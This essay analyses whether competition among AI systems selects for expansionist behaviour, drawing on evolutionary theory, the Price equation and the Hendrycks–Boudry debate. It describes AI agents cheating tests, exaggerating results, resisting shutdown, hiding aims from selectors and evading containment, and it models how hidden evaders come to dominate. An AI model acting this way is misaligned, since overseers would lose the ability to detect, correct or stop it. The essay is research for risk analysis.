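# Whether competition among many AI systems selects for expansionist dispositions

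## What selection for expansion means

In natural selection, some variants in a population become common because they last longer, or leave more copies, than the others. Biologists developed the theory for living things. Economists and anthropologists have used it to explain which firms and societies survived, and a growing number of researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Companies run many AI agents (systems that plan, use tools and act with little human direction), and both the agents and the companies compete for money, computing power and users. If a few of them tend to take more than they need, and taking more helps them outlast the rest, that tendency could become common even though hardly anyone designed it in. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among corporations and militaries would have roughly this effect.

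Selection for expansion would spread expansionist dispositions, meaning stable tendencies, intended or not, to acquire resources, territory or influence beyond what the present task or need requires. Such a disposition is different from growth, since a firm can become enormous because customers like its product, and an expansionist system can stay small because its attempts fail. It also doesn't always cause harm. A system that acquires idle computing time at night may take nothing that anyone else wanted. A record of large firms getting larger is therefore weak evidence of selection for expansion, and weaker evidence still that anyone was harmed.

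### A question about populations

Much of the debate about AI and power concerns whether a single capable system, given some goal, would try to gain power. Researchers could in principle settle that by studying the one system. Whether a population of systems becomes expansionist is a separate question, and it can have a different answer. Suppose 99 systems in 100 have no expansionist tendency. A system picked at random is almost certainly harmless in this respect, yet the population may still end up mostly expansionist if the hundredth system and its successors multiply faster than the others. Conversely, every system might start out mildly expansionist, and the trait could fade because it doesn't help systems multiply.

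Andrew Critch presents a version of the population view in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In Critch's story, companies adopt software that automates management, those that automate less fall behind, and humans eventually lose control of a web of automated firms. Critch tells three versions, which differ in which jobs are automated first and how the banks respond, but all end the same way. They illustrate that fixing or shutting down one system may not stop the process, because another will take over its part. The stories are invented, so they show only that such a process is conceivable. They also combine selection with adaptation, since many of the firms survive by changing how they operate under pressure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) makes a related distinction between selection pressure and competitive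 pressure, which can exist even where nothing is able to adapt.

### Lewontin's conditions and the levels of selection

The usual definition of selection goes back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Differential success: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
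3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since made the third condition more precise. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), he points out that the trait has to be heritable but success does not. If tall parents have more children this generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height then stops affecting how many children people have.

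Lewontin's conditions don't require inheritance to be genetic. It could be cultural, and presumably it could also happen by copying a model's weights (the numbers set by training) or reusing its code. The conditions don't require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, though neither strain is starving the other. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random, and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is not important in biological theory. A developer who chooses which model to build on is selecting, just as a pigeon breeder is.

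Selection for expansion could act on AI at three levels at least, those of model lineages, agents and firms. A model lineage is a line of AI models in which later ones inherit weights, data or training methods from earlier ones. It succeeds by getting successors and computers to run them on. Agents built on one model may share the same weights, so they differ in instructions, memory and tools, and an operator copies the set-up that earned the most. Firms pass on strategies and habits, and their survival depends on profit and access to capital.

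The thing that competes is often different from the thing that gets copied. Philosophers of biology call the thing that competes an "interactor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that some things replicate more than others. An AI firm, for example, might win because of its sales team and spread its model's disposition to millions of users. If that disposition were expansionist, expansionism would be a correlated trait, meaning it would spread because it is linked to something else under selection.

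Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles crowd out normal ones inside the cell, while fungi that carry only the abnormal particles die. An AI agent that takes more than its share of a firm's computing budget might likewise get copied inside the firm while the firm loses money.

### Planning and imitation

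In instrumental acquisition, an AI system gathers resources because it reasons that they would help with its goal. A lone system with no rivals or predecessors could do this. Selection requires a population but no reasoning. Both can produce the same behaviour at a given time, but a planner can drop the behaviour as soon as it stops being useful, whereas a selected disposition lasts until the systems that have it become less common or someone retrains them.

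Imitation is harder to tell apart from selection because the two produce similar numbers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden cheat would pass. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

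Every agent in those rounds ran on fixed weights, and the cheaters did not multiply at the expense of the honest agents, so no fitter variant was taking over, even though a chart of the rounds would look that way. Inheritance was also weak. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if not. The cheat itself could fairly be described as what was selected, and Hammond and colleagues do allow for selection among cultural practices, but that kind of selection calls for a different remedy. In one of Vaid's team experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, and two warnings from honest agents cut that number to 2, with no need to change which agents survived.

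### How fast a small advantage spreads

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank 2012) gives a type's share after one round of selection as its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness, where fitness is the rate at which a type leaves successors. When the expansionists' share is divided by everyone else's to get the odds, the average fitness cancels. Each round therefore multiplies the odds by the expansionists' fitness divided by everyone else's.

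Suppose expansionists grow 5% faster than the rest of the population each round. The ratio of expansionists to others then multiplies by 1.05 per round. Growing from 1% of the population to half means raising that ratio from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 95 rounds. That is under two years if a round is a week, 47 years if it is the six months between one model and its successor, and about 1,900 years if it is a human generation of 20 years. A round has to be a cycle of copying and replacement, so running the same agent for a week doesn't count.

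Rarity slows this down less than one might expect. With a steady 5% advantage, making expansionists ten times rarer at the start adds only about 47 rounds, so one expansionist in a million would need 284 rounds. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves that adaptation by selection alone can still take arbitrarily long when the favoured type starts out rare. The size of the advantage matters far more than rarity, since reducing it from 5% to 1% raises the original 95 rounds to 462.

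A difference in copying speed can also be mistaken for a difference in disposition. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose members each split into two, one type every day and the other every second day. Individuals of both types leave the same number of offspring, but the faster population doubles daily while the slower one grows by about 41% a day. A lineage of AI systems that releases successors sooner would gain share in the same way, even if it had little tendency to acquire resources.

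All of this assumes that expansion brings a net advantage. Suppose it brings the same 5% gain but also an 8% loss from lost customers, legal trouble or fights with rivals. The odds now multiply by 0.97 each round, and a population that began half expansionist is about 5% expansionist after 95 rounds. An advantage may also shrink as more systems share it, because expansionists come into conflict with one another more often. If the 5% advantage falls by one percentage point for every ten-point rise in the expansionist share, it reaches zero when half the population is expansionist, and the spread stops there.

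Expansion can also shrink a lineage over time even when its average gain is positive. If expansion multiplies a lineage's size relative to its rivals by 1.4 in good rounds and by 0.7 in bad ones, and both are equally likely, the average gain is 5%. But a good round followed by a bad one multiplies the lineage by 0.98, so over time it shrinks. Lo and Zhao's model depends on this kind of shared risk. In the model, a lineage whose members all make the same bet dies out the first time the bet fails, and the fastest long-run growth comes from splitting the members between two actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. Thousands of copies of one AI model, all facing the same regulatory crackdown, look much like a lineage making a single bet.

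### The Price equation and what "regardless of design" means

Growth rates leave something out. AI systems change between one generation and the next, often because developers change them on purpose. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, puts both kinds of change in one line:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Here z is any measurable trait, such as a score for how strongly a system tends to expand. Each system's fitness is w, and the average fitness is W. Δz is the gap between a system's score and the average score of its successors. Cov is covariance, which is positive when high scorers leave more successors, and E is the average over the population.

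The covariance term is the selection term, which gives the change that would occur if successors were exact copies of their parents. The transmission term covers all other changes between parent and successor, with more weight on parents that leave more successors. For AI, these changes include retraining. Hammond and colleagues call gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, the most salient selection pressure on today's systems, but they also compare it to the growth of a single organism. The comparison to growth fits better here, so training belongs under transmission.

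The terms can cancel. In a population of 100 agents, for example, half might have an expansion score of 2 and half a score of 6, so the average is 4. The low scorers leave 45 successors and the high scorers leave 55. With exact copying, the new average is 4.2, so the selection term is +0.2. If the developer then retrains every successor in a way that lowers its score by 0.2, the average returns to 4. If the developer could retrain only the 55 successors with a score of 6, each of their scores would have to fall by about 0.36 to cancel the selection term. If retraining lowered every score by only 0.1, the average would rise by 0.1 a round.

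Frank (2011) notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that selection and transmission often push a trait in opposite directions and can come into balance. Godfrey-Smith reports a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealthier parents have more children and wealth runs in families, but children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. In a worked example with 12 individuals, the next generation has exactly the same mix of rich and poor as the current one.

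Critics including Martin Nowak have called the equation a tautology, and Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations whose members can be linked. It can't forecast anything without values for the fitnesses and the changes, and it covers only one step at a time. The selection term also depends on variation, so in the example it would shrink as the high scorers took over, unless new differences kept appearing. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) applies the equation's logic to AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. Without further assumptions, even average fitness need not rise, because successors can differ from their parents in any direction.

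Design affects every round through the transmission term, so the claim that competition will produce expansionist AI "regardless of design" has to mean that selection increases expansionism faster than developers correct it. Whether it does depends partly on timing. If operators copy agents weekly and developers retrain the underlying model every six months, there are 26 rounds of selection for each correction. With a 5% advantage per round, an expansionist minority of 1% will have grown to about 3.5% before developers intervene. The transmission term can also have the opposite sign. If developers train for revenue and the training happens to make systems more acquisitive, expansionism will spread because of design, even without selection.

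### Five conditions to check

Rana and Singh (2026) complain in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that talk of evolving AI gives regulators nothing to measure, and they ask for a test of when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. Five conditions seem to matter for expansion in particular. They go beyond Lewontin's three because the claim is that expansionists will come to dominate, not only that their share will rise a little.

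1. Heritable differences. Systems or firms must differ in how strongly they tend to expand, and successors must take after their predecessors in this. A thousand agents with the same weights, instructions and memory offer nothing to select among.
2. Rivalry over resources. Lewontin's bacteria show that selection can do without it, but displacement can't. While computing power and customers are growing for everyone, restrained systems can lose share and still do perfectly well.
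3. Replacement of losers. Those that fall behind must shrink, close or stop getting copied. If they live on subsidies, or survive by adopting the winners' methods, there is less selection among them, although imitation may still spread the behaviour.
4. A net gain from expanding. The gain has to exceed the costs, compounded over good rounds and bad, and it has to last as expansionists become common.
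5. No authority able to stop it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, separate "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from the open environment. A breeder can refuse to copy an expansionist system however well it performs. Whether the breeder will recognise one is less certain. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the same three biologists and AI researchers warn that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for, and that usefulness trades off against controllability.

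## The argument from natural selection and the reply from breeding

Since 2023, the dispute over Hendrycks's argument has mostly been about whether people act as the breeders of AI systems, and how much control that gives them. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to keep AI safe, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and altruistic agents built by some developers won't help much, because other developers' agents will outcompete them.

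### From competing firms to selfish agents

The process starts when firms and armed forces hand work to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and faster than people. Rivals that refuse fall behind. Managers check the agents' work carefully at first and less carefully after months without a mistake. Eventually they give the agents vague instructions, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. The agents also differ, because their owners want different things and set different limits. In Hendrycks's example, a less scrupulous firm replaces "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the weaker rule has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus a few profitable illegal ones, so it tends to earn more, and other firms copy it. Later, AI systems design their own successors, which shortens the generations and gives people less control over each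 one.

Hendrycks can easily show that AI agents inherit traits, since firms can copy an agent, imitate it, or train a new one from scratch with the same architecture and data, and each method carries something over. But on Godfrey-Smith's account, the particular trait being selected has to be heritable. A model trained on its predecessor's data might keep the predecessor's writing style but lose its tendency to hoard computing time. Hendrycks gives no reason to expect the hoarding to carry over as reliably as the style.

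The claim that weaker limits lead to higher earnings is shakier. Extra options help an agent only if nobody else reacts to its having them. A bank that knows an agent would steal when unobserved won't give it an account, so the law-abiding agent gets the work instead.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Cowen asked why someone who put the probability of doom above 80% had offered no formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have so many. A model would have to account for people copying and recommending the AIs that please them, and Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include the kind of contracts between employers and workers that economists study. He suggested that if AIs don't mind risk, the right contract might get the best possible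 work out of them.

That suggestion could backfire. In the textbook contract for a worker who doesn't mind risk, the worker pays the employer a fixed fee and keeps everything earned beyond it. An AI agent on those terms would profit from every extra resource it acquired. Hendrycks's argument remains verbal, though researchers including Lo and Zhao have since built formal models.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. As evidence, he cites the move from programs like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer whose explicit rules engineers could inspect, to deep-learning systems that nobody fully understands. Developers did give up transparency for performance, which shows that they will trade away a safety property under pressure. That matters for the argument, but opaque systems aren't necessarily selfish.

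### Why altruism might not extend to people

Evolution has produced altruism too. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for neighbours that failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. Hendrycks therefore examines whether the mechanisms biologists use to explain such cases would work between AIs and people.

Reciprocity sustains cooperation when individuals meet repeatedly or have reputations to protect. Each side needs something to offer, and Hendrycks expects people to have little to offer far more capable AIs. Kin selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times the benefit to the relative exceeds the cost to the helper. AIs and people have no common ancestry, so their relatedness is about zero and no benefit to people is large enough for kin selection to favour AIs helping them. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect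 the conclusion.) Copies of one model are almost perfectly related, so kin selection would favour AIs that help one another. Group selection is also biased towards cooperation among AIs, because a group of AIs and people would have to outcompete groups of AIs alone.

An intelligent AI might also work out that harming people is wrong. This would protect people only if moral truths exist and can be discovered, those truths favour people, and the AI acts on them. Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to rely on all three. He sees more promise in incentives, in a built-in equivalent of a conscience, and in institutions that let cooperators band together against exploiters.

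The claim about reciprocity is weaker than the one about kinship. People own the data centres, hold the money and run the courts, and AIs wouldn't gain any of that just by being more intelligent. Reciprocity would fail once AIs could get these things without people's consent, so Hendrycks assumes some of the loss of control that the argument is meant to explain.

The list also omits selective breeding. Reciprocity, kinship and group selection explain how altruism evolves when nobody chooses who reproduces. Sheepdogs obey shepherds because shepherds bred from the dogs that obeyed, and none of those three mechanisms is needed to explain their obedience.

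### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", a set of dimensions along which a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. These dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as a trait changes, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Empires and human societies are marginal cases of natural selection because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing.

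AI development also differs from textbook natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from rival lineages, and they make large leaps where organisms mostly change by small steps. Above all, developers have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on foresight in choosing what to keep. Even if variation were random, they argue, intelligent selectors would have a decisive effect on what survives.

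They also argue that selection weakens when lineages borrow from one another. This seems doubtful, because bacteria pass resistance genes between lineages, which helps resistance spread. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that AI could evolve unusually fast.

Their point about foresight is stronger. Hendrycks, like Godfrey-Smith, sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection. That is fair when asking whether selection occurs, but the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. Owners kill dogs that attack people, or refuse to breed from them, so meekness has spread in many breeds under conditions that fully meet Lewontin's criteria for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses a broad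 meaning of natural selection to show that AI evolves, then a narrower one, blind selection, to show that it will turn out selfish. This criticism fits Hendrycks's examples of infanticidal lions and deceitful cuckoos. It fits the firm with the weaker rule less well, because people there deliberately choose the lawbreaking agent for its higher earnings.

Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while GPT-4 was fully domesticated because it had no part in making GPT-5. A domesticated system needn't be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while deciding which ones to copy.

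One objection is that a capable AI could hide its selfish aims from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that deception would be a Darwinian threat only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This reply works against arguments that rely on selection alone to explain where selfishness comes from. It is less reassuring if training introduces a little selfishness by accident, because selection could then preserve it.

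Boudry and Friederich concede that they would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed over many generations for computing time and money. They call this "going feral".

### Selfish, useful and expansionist

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of a system's own information, often at the expense of others. The system need not intend this, so an AI that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed will often count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, describes selfish traits as ones that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Selfish AIs expand their influence by definition under that wording, but not necessarily under Hendrycks's own.

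Selfish behavior need not be expansionist. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. This is thoroughly selfish, but the fluke takes only what its life cycle requires. Likewise, parasites in Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, spread by skipping computationally demanding copying steps and using their hosts' code. A chatbot could spread to millions of users through flattery without acquiring any resource it didn't need. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could even describe cocker spaniels' genes as using floppy ears to manipulate breeders.

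Hendrycks lists four traits that might evolve repeatedly in unrelated AI systems: being useful, appearing useful, resisting deactivation and seeking power. Only the last is expansionist. An AI that a firm relies on too heavily to switch off will persist, but it may never grow. Hendrycks expects power-seeking to spread because influence and resources help an agent achieve its creator's goals, which leads to further adoption. Whether power-seeking spreads this way depends on what creators reward.

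Expansion can also occur without selfishness. Suppose an agent buys up every spare server for its owner, who replaces the agent with a rival developer's model a month later. The agent was expansionist even though its lineage gained nothing.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that organisms have drives for survival and resources because they must constantly maintain themselves, and natural selection removed those that failed. People select technologies for usefulness, so he expects selection to make AI submissive, even sycophantic, rather than expansionist. The danger he sees is chatbots that encourage their users' delusions. The engineer Eric Drexler makes the related point in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, whereas natural selection acts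 on whole organisms that have to survive.

Drexler's description fits training, but after training, operators do keep, copy or discard whole agents. Heylighen does not specify whom the AI is useful to. A trading agent that corners a market is extremely useful to its owner. Boudry and Friederich mention dogs bred to be vicious towards everyone except their guardians, and an AI agent could similarly be obedient to its owner and expansionist towards everyone else. Breeding for docility protects the breeder, but it protects strangers only if the breeder cares about them or has to pay for the damage.

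### Whether a market can act as a breeder

The population of AI agents as a whole has no equivalent of the kennel owner who decides what the next litter should be like. A market in AI agents seems closest to what Darwin called unconscious selection, a category between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People kept their favourite animals, which changed the breed even though they had no plan to change it.

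Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results that no participant intended, but they point to two industries that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers care about it, and a disaster can ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

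Airline customers, however, have reason to demand safety because they are on the plane themselves. When an AI agent takes computing power or market share from others, its customer gains and other people lose, so customers have less reason to demand restraint. Nuclear power is a better comparison, since an accident harms neighbours who never chose the reactor, but regulators probably did more than customers to raise standards in that industry. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulating AI may be harder. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could fail in many ways that nobody has listed.

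Writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller and colleagues challenged the comparison with domestication. They see the situation as more like ecology than husbandry, because anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and pass it on. Even if the developer selected for docility, an online platform may then select for engagement or for getting past filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability.

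Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many people is still breeding, even when they don't coordinate, as with the thousands who produced medieval crops and dog breeds. Boudry argues that a variety of tastes makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one type, just as dog breeds diverged. If criminals breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes. Boudry's essay also ran in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and the journal later printed a condensed version.

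Buyers' varied tastes cancel out only where they differ. In the Price equation, the selection term for the whole market is the average of the buyers' separate effects, weighted by each group's share of the copying. Suppose buyers who account for 60% of the copying like agents that acquire aggressively on their behalf, and their choices alone would raise the average expansion score by 0.2 a round. The remaining buyers dislike such agents, and their choices alone would lower the score by 0.1. Together they raise it by 0.08 a round (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1). People chose to make every copy in this example, but the population still becomes more expansionist without anyone having wanted it to.

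So Boudry may be right to call the market a form of breeding, but that tells us little about whether it selects for expansion. That depends much more on whether buyers who disagree about everything else all reward agents for acquiring things. If they do, the market will favor acquisitive agents even though many different buyers are doing the selecting.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues also argue that AI differs from livestock in the trait that people breed for. Farmers who bred cows for milk did not make them better at escaping, but developers who breed AI for cognitive ability may make it better at deceiving the people in charge or evading their control. A figure from the article, which appears in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, illustrates this point. Even so, The Brighter Side of News reports that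 Müller and colleagues consider catastrophe less likely with breeders than in an open ecosystem.

Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades. They now far outclass every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example shows that more capability needn't mean less control, but a chess program can act only on the board. An agent that can plan, write software and persuade people has abilities it could use to evade its operators, whether or not it has any tendency to do so.

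The disagreement depends on the correlation between agents' ability and their controllability, and the theory of breeding gives an idea of how large that correlation would have to be to matter. Suppose developers rank a large population of agents by ability and copy only the top tenth. If ability follows a bell curve, the copied agents average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in ability. Average controllability stays the same if it is uncorrelated with ability, but falls by about half a standard deviation in a single round if the correlation is −0.3.

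Developers can respond by selecting for controllability as well. If controllability and ability have a correlation of −0.3, giving controllability just enough weight to stop its decline would reduce the gain in ability by only about 5%. With a correlation of −0.8, the reduction would be 40%. These figures assume that developers can measure controllability perfectly. If their test correlates at only 0.5 with actual controllability, the reduction in the milder case rises from 5% to about 16%. Müller and colleagues are therefore right that breeding for intelligence could erode control, but how much ability developers would have to give up to prevent this depends on numbers that neither side supplies. A firm in a close race might be unwilling to give up even 5% of the gain.

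In July 2026, Müller and colleagues replied to Boudry in the journal, stressing the limits of judging AI by its outward behaviour. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected dogs this way for thousands of years without knowing genetics. That is true, but breeding this way sometimes went wrong, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

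AI also differs from dogs in that people can copy one individual far more widely. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 10,000 independent tests will miss the fault 99% of the time. A dog with a fault that rare would probably never show it, but if copies of the model handle ten million tasks a day, they will fail about ten times a day.

Boudry also denies that today's language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the eyes fool predators, but he argues that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on whether it fools people. This seems too strong. If operators copy the agents that report the best results, an agent that exaggerates its results will have more copies until somebody checks. Boudry's other answer, that developers who notice such behaviour retrain the model, is more convincing,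 though the outcome then depends on how often they notice.

### Escape from control

Everyone in the exchange agrees that uncontrolled selection would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues' examples include the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry notes that people chose the coding benchmarks that decide which agents produce offspring, which makes the process breeding, however inventive the agents become. The July reply cites reports of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit instructions, although Müller and colleagues say that evolution hasn't produced this ability so far.

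If some systems did escape, they might consume a great deal without being expansionist. The HUN-REN Centre warns that an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert resources that people need. If a program needed one processor and copied itself once a day, and its copies did the same, there would be about a billion copies after 30 days, none of which took more than it needed to run. The harm would come from the number of copies, so testing individual copies for acquisitive dispositions could miss it.

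Müller and colleagues argue further that imperfect containment selects for evasion, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees. This selection could mislead operators. Suppose expansionist agents grow 5% faster than the rest, and operators catch and delete 10% of them each round. Their odds relative to the rest are then multiplied by 0.945 each round, so their share shrinks. But suppose a few hide so well that operators catch only 2% of those each round. The odds of these hidden agents are multiplied by 1.029. If the visible kind starts at 1% of the population and the hidden kind at 0.01%, their combined share falls below 0.1% after about 50 rounds, and the operators could easily believe they had solved the problem. After about 160 rounds the total is back at 1%, and nearly all of the expansionists are the hidden kind.

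Containment doesn't have to be perfect to prevent this, just as health workers didn't have to vaccinate everyone to eradicate smallpox. To cancel a 5% advantage, operators have to catch about one in 21 each round, even among the best hiders. But new ways of hiding may keep appearing, so a catch rate that is high enough this year may be too low next year.

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that human hunters drove many large animals to extinction, but expects well-behaved AIs to help defend against feral ones. These comparisons offer some reassurance about human survival but less about selection for expansion, since self-spreading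 programs have survived throughout the decades-long stalemate with antivirus software.

The two sides agree more about policy than about how likely selection is to favour expansion. Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about the precautionary principle, which Müller and colleagues invoke because the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry replies that precaution can also harm people, as when children went blind from vitamin A deficiency while opponents of genetic modification blocked Golden Rice. He allows for a narrower principle against catastrophe. The precautionary principle concerns how to act under uncertainty, so it gives no reason to think that selection is more likely to favour expansion.

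Rana and Singh propose assessing whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, whether it can change them, whether anything selects among the results, and whether it has access to outside tools and resources. Developers of high-impact systems would have to keep records of each lineage and pass shutdown tests specified in advance. They would also have to respect fixed limits, including no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing and no unsupervised self-deployment.

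These checks would show whether a population of AI systems can evolve, but not whether it is evolving towards expansion. For that, auditors would also need to know how much each variant acquires beyond what its task requires, and whether the variants that acquire more leave more successors. The lineage records that Rana and Singh want developers to keep should already show how many successors each variant leaves, and developers could add the figures for acquisition.

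## Whether agents that plan ahead escape selection

An AI agent that plans far ahead might gather money and computing power whatever it ultimately wants, because both are useful for nearly everything. If one agent wants to cure diseases and another wants to make paperclips, but both spend the next decade buying data centres at the same rate, neither outgrows the other. The covariance in the Price equation between what agents value and how many successors they leave would then be zero, so competition would not change the mix of values. Records of how much each agent acquires would reveal selection only if some agents acquired more than others.

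This is a serious objection to the claim that competition produces expansionist values. But it assumes that every capable agent expands, so it gives little reason to worry less about expansionist behaviour.

### Why different goals might lead to the same acquisitions

Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Tarsney formalises this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). In this model, an agent chooses between situations, each of which lets it bring about certain probability distributions over final outcomes. A situation gives the agent more power if it offers a wider range of these distributions. Tarsney then draws the agent's goals at random, without favouring any outcome, and works out which situation the agent would choose.

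If one situation offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though the agent may have no use for the extra options. If the situation widens the agent's options in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly would, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and would even accept some small risk to get there.

Most real choices open some options and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, because its chance of getting an outcome it likes is 1 there and 5/6 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance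 is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position is therefore more powerful for both agents. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

The prediction works better for an agent with a good chance at near-absolute power, because such power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney thinks that convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how agents will behave in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want. This weakens the objection from planning when many AI systems compete, because different goals may well lead to different behaviour, and selection can then favour some behaviours over others.

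*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges another step in the argument. It objects that many agents won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help them achieve their goals. Most accountants, for example, aren't planning to embezzle, even though the money would help them pay for whatever they want.

An agent might also be averse to seeking power, and turn it down even when it would serve the agent's other goals. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still lean towards power on balance. That is reasonable for random agents, but developers don't choose goals at random and could deliberately train in an aversion. The aversion might still not last under competition, because averse agents would behave differently from their rivals.

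An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Power becomes rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Spreading first and spending later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman applied the objection from planning to an extreme case, a race between two civilisations to settle the universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Locusts seem certain to win, because they put no resources into happiness.

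Shulman argued that the Locusts would barely win, because the Eudaimonians can spread at nearly full speed until they reach the last accessible galaxies, and only then start making people happy. Their self-replicating probes would have to carry an instruction to do this. But any such probe already needs propulsion, factories, and enormous stores of data, so the instruction might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light year behind, and an unlucky meteorite strike could easily make a bigger difference than that.

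The argument depends on the race ending. Shulman pointed out that the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. If unclaimed resources were unlimited, even a penalty of one trillionth would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones and take nearly everything.

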